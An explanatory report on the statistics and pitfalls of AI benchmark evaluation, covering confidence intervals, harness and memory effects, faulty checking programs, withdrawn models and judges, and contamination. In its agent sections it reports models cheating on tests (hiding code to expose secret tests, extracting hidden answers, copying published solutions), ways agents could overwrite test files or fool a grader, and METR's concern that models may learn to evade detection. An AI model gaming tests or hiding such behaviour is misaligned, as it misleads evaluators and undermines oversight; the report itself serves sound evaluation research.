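For 83 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 75.6% to 90.4%. If an evaluator repeated the procedure with many fresh sets of similar questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

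The simple interval works badly for short tests and extreme scores. A model that gets 30 out of 30 would have a standard error of zero, as if nobody could doubt that it would get the next question right. The Wilson interval avoids this by pulling the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when the test is short:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a score of 83 out of 100, the interval is 74% to 89%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the same range and calls for such intervals in almost all evaluations.

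If a model answers 15 of the 30 questions on AIME'24 correctly, the standard error is 9.1 points and the 95% Wilson interval is 33% to 67%, so its true success rate could be as low as a third or as high as two-thirds. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

Both formulas assume independent questions. Suppose the 100 questions consist of 20 reading passages with five questions each. A model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong, so the test provides less information than 100 independent questions would. With m questions per passage and a correlation of ρ between results on the same passage, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For m = 5 and ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1.7, and the standard error for a score of 83% rises from 3.8 to 6.5 points.

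Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. Sarkar allowed for this when he ranked eight models by how consistently they listed the parts of a prompt. He drew new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and kept all the answers to each prompt together. He then ranked the models again on each new set. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the draws, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The ranking was therefore too unstable to establish which model was best, though it did identify the worst. The model ranked first had results for only three prompts.

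### Comparing two models on the same questions

ISED also gives the example of a second model that scores 87 out of 100, and warns that because the two intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think it better. The caution is right for these scores, but overlap is a poor test in general. Each interval allows for the luck of getting an easy or hard set of questions. When both models answer the same questions, much of that luck affects both scores and cancels out in the difference between them.

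An evaluator should therefore count the questions on which the models disagree. If neither model is better, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. In the invented results below, model A always scores 83 out of 100:

| Model B's score | Only A right | Only B right | Chance of so uneven a split |
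|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| 87 | 10 | 14 | 54% |
| 91 | 1 | 9 | 2% |
| 91 | 8 | 16 | 15% |

The Wilson interval for 91 out of 100 is 84% to 95%, which overlaps with model A's 74% to 89%. In the third row, B's lead is still statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the fourth row, the scores and intervals are the same, but the evidence is much weaker because each model got some questions right that the other got wrong. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the published scores alone. They need the result for each question, or at least the number of questions that only one model got right.

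The standard error of the difference follows from the same counts. If b questions are right only for A and c only for B, it is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This formula gives 3.1 points for the third row and 4.8 for the fourth. The 95% interval for B's lead of 8 points is therefore about 2 to 14 points in the third row and −1 to 17 in the fourth. When there are only a few disagreements, as in the first row, the formula is unreliable and the coin-toss calculation is safer.

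A non-significant difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good, because the test may be too short to detect a difference. Du and colleagues checked whether their partial fix harmed accuracy on 600 maths problems, of which 34 were solved only without the fix and 30 only with it. They calculated an interval of −4.3 to +2.9 points for the change in accuracy, so they could conclude that any harm was probably smaller than their 5-point limit.

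### These questions, or questions like them

A score of 83% on a 100-item test can be used to estimate how well the model does on those 100 items, or how well it would do on similar items that are not in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST also known as AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The best estimate is often nearly the same for both, but the uncertainty is different.

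Take an invented model that always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong and has a 50% chance on each of the other 30. Its average score is 75%. If the evaluator runs every question K times, the two standard errors are:

Benchmark accuracy: √(W / nK)

Generalized accuracy: √(B / n + W / nK)

W is the variance of repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all questions, here 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. B is the variance of the model's chance of success across questions, here 0.1125.

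| Runs per question | Standard error, these 100 questions | Standard error, similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 1.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 3.4 points |

More runs can make the standard error for benchmark accuracy as small as the evaluator likes. They soon stop reducing the standard error for generalized accuracy, because even 100 runs of the same questions provide no information about other questions. A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 separate questions. That would give a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and far too small for generalized accuracy.

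The formula for a proportion in the previous part gives 4.3 points here, so it is right for generalized accuracy from one run but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, makes the same point and adds that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider set of questions.

STILL-3, one of the models Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran, shows why the choice of target matters. It beat DeepSeek's original by 6.0 points on AIME'24. With ten runs each, the run-to-run standard error of that gap is √((5.5² + 4.8²) / 10) = 2.3 points, so the lead on those 30 problems is probably real. On the next year's contest, the lead was 1.7 points with a standard error of 2.6, which is no evidence of a gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues count STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement, which is reasonable for its general ability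 in maths but not for its AIME'24 score.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that other sciences have long used, for estimating generalized accuracy. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A model with ability 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 50% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from every model's answers. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. This assumption lets it estimate performance on questions outside the test.

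Across 22 leading models and three benchmarks, the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy that were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower intervals. It also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the models.

In another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently from run to run than each logic problem, but the table problems varied more in difficulty. More runs would therefore help most with the logic task, and more questions with the table task.

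The narrower intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions, although NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions. Nobody draws benchmark questions at random from a list of all possible questions, so the population of similar questions is partly hypothetical. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* adds that narrower intervals do not show whether a score carries over to other task formats or to real use.

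### One run, an average or a majority vote

Evaluators can turn repeated answers into a headline figure in several ways. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of another 50. A single run will score 60% on average, but it could easily score anywhere from 51% to 69% even when the questions stay the same. The mean of ten runs estimates the same 60%, usually to within 3 points, and is the better figure for someone who will ask the model each question once.

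A majority vote, which counts only the most common answer to each question, estimates a different quantity from the mean score. With enough votes, the model gets all of the first 50 questions right. It answers each of the other 50 correctly 40% of the time, so the result there depends on whether its wrong answers agree. If it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, that answer wins the vote and the final score is 50%. If its wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer wins and the final score is 100%. The mean score is 60% in both cases.

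A vote score is therefore useful to a company that will pay for the extra computation to have its product ask several times and take the most common answer. Comparing it with another model's single-run score is misleading. The report also has to state the number of votes, since five votes and fifty can give different results. Neither a vote score nor a single-run score shows whether an agent succeeds every time, or whether a harmful request gets through at least once in many attempts.

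The right number of runs depends on the length of the test. Ten runs of AIME'24 produce 300 answers, fewer than one run of MATH-500, so evaluators have little excuse for publishing a single run of such a short test. For expensive tests, statistical models can make better use of a few runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that its method, given five trials per task, produced results close to those from 80 trials. Evaluators who can do only one run can still publish the number of questions, the temperature and an interval. In the example above, they would report 83% on 100 questions from one run at temperature 0.8, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for similar questions.

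## How tools, budgets and cheating affect agent evaluations

In an agent evaluation, the model works on a simulated computer over many steps and a program checks the result, whereas a question-answering test only has the harness grade a written reply. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests agents on command-line work. According to Epoch AI, each Terminal-Bench task is a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. Docker is software that runs small, isolated computers, called containers, inside a larger one. The agent runs a command in the container and reads the output before choosing the next command. When the agent finishes or reaches a limit, the test script gives it a pass or a fail.

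An agent asked to repair a program that prints the wrong date can score zero for several reasons. The model may be unable to find the fault, the scaffold may have no tool for editing files, or the repair may take 60 steps when the evaluator allows only 50. The container may also run out of memory while the agent installs software, or the test script may look for a file name that isn't in the instructions.

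The scaffold often matters most. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real software projects, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Few published results account for the scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier results for nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold.

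### Memory, time and money

Evaluators rarely report the memory and processor limits of their containers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks.

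Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six allowances and kept the model, harness and tasks the same:

| Allowance | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | within chance variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | about +6 points |

Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by another 1.6 points and increased the score by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a pass, that would explain less than half of the increase, so the rest must have come from tasks that the agent could now solve in a new way. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software, which uses up a small container's memory before they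 have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use memory sparingly, while a generous limit favours agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools.

The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It tested mainly its own models, so the size of the effect on other models is less certain.

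Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, which also gives agents eight hours for every task. Leading models now rarely run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so a limit on tokens or money could affect the two models very differently.

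Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting cost alongside accuracy. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost, so a buyer with a fixed budget might prefer o4-mini. A bigger budget does not always help, since higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of the team's runs.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day the model launched in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of private games. ARC Prize's harnesses also serve as scaffolds.

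The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. On the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It saves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing earlier material with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters. OpenAI examined games played by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's reasoning, so the model had to interpret the game again from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. With saved reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,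 and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and in customers using its newer software connection, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point the same way:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
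| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores are the best results on each harness, and they come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both use maximum effort and about 80 when both use low effort. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about 3 on the adapter. A model that loses its earlier reasoning probably has to redo much of it before every move, which would also explain why the Standard runs cost more at every setting.

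The 62.7% shows how Astra compares with other companies' models when all of them use the same simple interface and have to manage their own notes. ARC Prize believes a future AI with general, human-level abilities should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The 99.9% shows how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI built for it. OpenAI argues this is the better test because it trains its models with these features and uses them in its products. That is a good argument for a customer who will use those products, but the 99.9% doesn't help anyone compare Astra with a model tested on the Standard harness.

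Many reports made that comparison anyway, setting the 99.9% from OpenAI's launch announcement against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness alone, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize also tested Astra on a third harness, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, plan fights and predict patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It now plans to publish both Standard and Provider Adapter scores, labeled as such.

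### Errors in checking programs

The program that checks an agent's work can accept bad work or reject good work. The agent that returned empty responses and passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, described in the first section, benefited from such a check. The program counted an impossible task as solved if the booking database had not changed. Zhu and colleagues found other errors in widely used benchmarks:

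| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | paid software work | agents can overwrite the test files | a score of 100% is possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench | write fast code for AI chips | tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | share of correct programs about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | use websites | websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | one agent's score 28 points too low |
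| CVE-Bench | attack websites | the check looks for a command in a log, not for its effect | scores 32.5% too high |

SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone could list the archive's contents and replace its files without the password. An agent could therefore swap each test for one that always passes, such as a check that 1 equals 1.

The CVE-Bench flaw involves an attack in which the intruder sends a database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then measures the delay. The checking program searched the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request, even where the database would never run it.

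The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that real agents got their scores this way. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are errors in the results of actual systems, so they are better evidence about the accuracy of published scores.

Fixing a benchmark can change every score but leave the ranking almost intact. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). Faulty checks are therefore a bigger problem for judging whether an agent can do a job than for judging which agent is better. This holds only if the agents exploit the faults equally often.

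### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a non-profit research group, could not obtain a reliable score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. It adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

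METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure is therefore not how long the agent can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

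An invented example shows how the treatment of cheating changes the result. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Assume that the odds of success (passes divided by fails) halve whenever the length of the task doubles. The time horizon is the length at which the odds are even:

time horizon = 16 hours × passes / fails

The table applies this formula to the invented results and gives METR's real estimates beside them. METR's calculation is more complicated because it combines results from tasks of many lengths.

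| Cheating attempts count as | Invented passes and fails | Invented time horizon | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 4 and 6 | about 11 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 4 and 2 | 32 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Passes | 8 and 2 | 64 hours | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. The resulting 11.3 hours describes how well the model works within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to pass by any means, and gives a figure far beyond the longest tasks in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting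 interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them may also favour the model if it cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve.

The choice also affects the ranking. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and OpenAI's own scores on other benchmarks suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.

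### Success once and success every time

An agent's results can also vary a great deal between runs of the same task, because a small difference in an early step changes what the agent sees afterwards. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be chance.

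An average over several runs gives a steadier score but hides how the failures are distributed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore calculate an outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task t. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The invented agents below each attempt ten tasks five times:

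| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Results | solves the same 6 tasks every time | solves every task in 3 of 5 runs |
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 6 | 10 |
| Tasks solved every time | 6 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A company could give agent A the six tasks it can do and leave the other four to people. It could not divide the work this way with agent B, which may fail at any task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same research group, uses this difference to argue that NIST should make repeated runs a basic requirement for evaluations. The NIST draft treats the number of runs as a setting to choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. However, agent B would be more useful than agent A to a programmer who can check each attempt and try again.

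Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team's overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

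The agents usually coped when the team simulated technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding. But many did worse when the team reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, so the prompt effects described in the second section also apply to agents.

The team used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might produce more consistent agents. Five runs are also too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task should have a consistency of 0, but with five runs the formula gives 0.2 on average. Because consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, the consistency score is useful only alongside the average score.

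### What transcripts add to a score

Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 agent runs at a cost of about $40,000. They used a language model to help examine the transcripts, which record every message, command and result in a run, from four of their nine benchmarks. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on the Hugging Face website and looked up the answer. Such a pass looks the same as a real solution in a score. Others had booked a flight with the wrong credit card, which would be far more serious in a real booking system than an ordinary failure.

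The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. One scaffold for τ-bench contained leaked data that invalidated its results, which the team discovered only after paying for the runs. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the prompt includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it was not sure it had enough, so its low score there reflects caution as well as ability.

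Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench transcripts to check whether agents followed the benchmark's airline rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. They used a language model to find the violations, and its findings need checking against human labels, just as an LLM judge's marks do. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to read failed and unusual runs themselves and to turn off internet access for tasks that do not need it.

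Even a complete transcript may leave out the model's reasoning. On the Provider Adapter, for example, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that Astra carries from one move to the next. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because seeing it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR warns that a future model that appears to cheat much less may have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators could not rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

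## Models, graders and tests that change after a result is published

A team can record every setting of an evaluation and still be unable to repeat it a few months later. The host may have updated or withdrawn the tested model or the LLM judge that graded its answers. The benchmark's maintainers may have corrected its questions. Newer models may also have learned the questions in training, in which case the test no longer measures the same thing, even though it still runs.

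### Updated and withdrawn models

Developers often offer a hosted model under both a general name, such as GPT-4, and dated names, such as GPT-4-0613 for the version of 13 June 2023. The general name may later refer to a different version. A dated version should keep the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so it protects evaluators against unannounced updates. However, the host can still change its software or number format, which can alter the answers, or withdraw the version.

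Sarkar tested open models through a commercial host, where he could request them only by name and could not check which weights produced the replies. An unannounced update would have looked just like random variation. The host withdrew four of the eight models in his main ranking on 15 July 2026, about a month after his tests. By mid-August, ten of the fifteen models named anywhere in his study were no longer available there. Sarkar had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, were inaccessible, but then noticed that his software timed out on any reply that took longer than 60 seconds. Because of the withdrawals, he could no longer test whether the timeout was the cause, so he retracted the finding.

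Benchmarks that use several hosted models are especially exposed. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, re-ran three benchmarks in which LLM judges rate answers to people seeking mental-health support:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Original judges replaced | Difference from the earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounselBench | 100 | at least 4 of 9 | mostly under 0.05 |
| MentalBench | 1,000 | 3 of 4 | almost none with the original judge and models, over 1.0 for some other combinations |
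| MentalChat16K | 200 | 2 of 2 | lower in nearly every category |

Most ratings on the first two benchmarks run from 1 to 5, and those on MentalChat16K from 1 to 10. Sprigler and colleagues call the first two reproducible because the original configurations are still accessible, and the third not fully reproducible because both of its judges have been withdrawn. They replaced models in all three, however, so they are using "reproducible" loosely. CounselBench's developers had recorded a dated version, GPT-4-0613, as one of the tested models, but the team had to use GPT-4.1 instead. The small differences on CounselBench are also partly due to ratings that hardly vary. For example, every judge gave every AI model's answers an average toxicity of 1.00, the lowest possible rating.

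The differences of more than a point on MentalBench involve models such as DeepSeek-LLaMA and Qwen-3, which anyone can download. Sprigler and colleagues suspect that the versions now available behave differently from those in the original study. They asked the original team where it had obtained the models but received no reply. The output limit is another possible cause, because some reasoning models used it up before they finished answering. Sprigler and colleagues therefore raised the limit for the Gemini models, but they list no increase for the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

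Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty with open models by keeping a copy of the model files and publishing the revision hash, a code that identifies their exact version. No host can withdraw that copy, although running a very large model requires expensive hardware. Evaluators of closed models can save only the models' answers.

### Withdrawn judges

A new judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave MentalChat16K answers lower ratings than the two withdrawn judges had given. The largest drops were in empathy, active listening and holistic understanding, while safety ratings changed less. The CounselBench results include average ratings of overall quality from several judges for the same answers:

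| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | GPT-4.1's answers | Llama 3.3's answers | People's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5 | 4.84 | 4.01 | 3.98 | 3.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.76 | 4.23 | 4.01 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.57 |

If an evaluator had to replace GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the judge, the rating of GPT-4.1's answers would fall by almost one point. The order of the four columns would hardly change, so the ranking is easier to reproduce than the ratings. Llama 3.1 gives all three models full marks, so it can't rank them.

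Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used successive versions of three open models as judges to score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change. If all the scores shift together, the evaluator can convert old scores to the new scale. If the proposals' ranking changes, no conversion can restore the order, and the new judge has to score the old proposals again. If the scores bunch together, they no longer separate good proposals from bad ones, and the evaluator should not use the new judge.

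| Change of judge | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific comment on each one. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores. The model distinguished good from bad in code review, so a judge that works on one task may fail on another. Some of the turnover in the top 30% would probably have occurred without a new version, because the judges ran at temperature 0.6 and their scores varied between runs.

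Newer judges are not always stricter, as the two more lenient models show, although the MentalChat16K results might suggest otherwise. Nor are newer judges consistently more accurate. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well successive models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Google's Gemini Flash peaked at version 3.6 on one test and then declined, while the smaller Flash Lite generally improved. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain between successive releases of MiniMax's models.

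Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before an evaluator changes judges, in which the old and new versions both score a fixed set of items of known quality. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the check then gave the matching diagnosis for two further pairs of judges. The check requires the old judge's scores, so an evaluator has to collect them before the host withdraws that judge.

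### Corrected benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified had already gone through one round of corrections when OpenAI audited it in February 2026. OpenAI had created this set of 500 coding problems in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

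Of the 138 problems that OpenAI chose from the benchmark, 82 (59.4%) are known to be flawed. In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details that the task did not specify. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct repair with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were hard, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 known flawed problems make up 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

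OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, made the same switch on its public dashboard, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python tasks, while the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro cover four programming languages. A chart that joined the two sets of scores would therefore make the change of test look like a change in ability.

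OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, about five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, had found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers had found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure may be higher partly because it also counts tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass.

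Evaluators need the result for each task to correct an old SWE-bench Pro score. Subtracting the broken share does not work, because models can pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed only 144, so even on the lower count of 200 broken tasks, each must have passed at least 56 of them. They may have passed because the tests were too weak, or because they guessed an unstated requirement or had memorized the solution.

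Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems instead of 50. Older Tier 4 scores therefore come from a different test, and comparing an older model fairly with a newer one requires running the older model on the corrected set. If the older model's host has withdrawn it, the evaluator can only regrade saved answers to problems whose wording has not changed.

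METR changed both the tasks and the calculation behind its time horizon estimates in 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, introduced a new set of tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. In March, METR fixed a fault in its statistical modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, although the model had not changed. Readers can compare models within the January table, which includes estimates for models as old as GPT-4. If they compare one model's January figure with another's later figure, part of the difference may come from the change in calculation.

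### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a developer trains a model on a benchmark's questions or answers. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmarks. OpenAI suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning referred to the software release that introduced that option.

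OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to try different prompts. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number, and it included the line numbers of the changed code. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, OpenAI also checked that it had not given them away in the strongest examples.

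The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI says models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but does not say by how much. This would distort a ranking only if some models had benefited more than others.

An agent can also find a published answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

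Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders check them, but future models may then be trained on them. An individual was able to audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks are public. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors themselves. Several measures reduce this trade-off between outside checking and training exposure, but none removes it.

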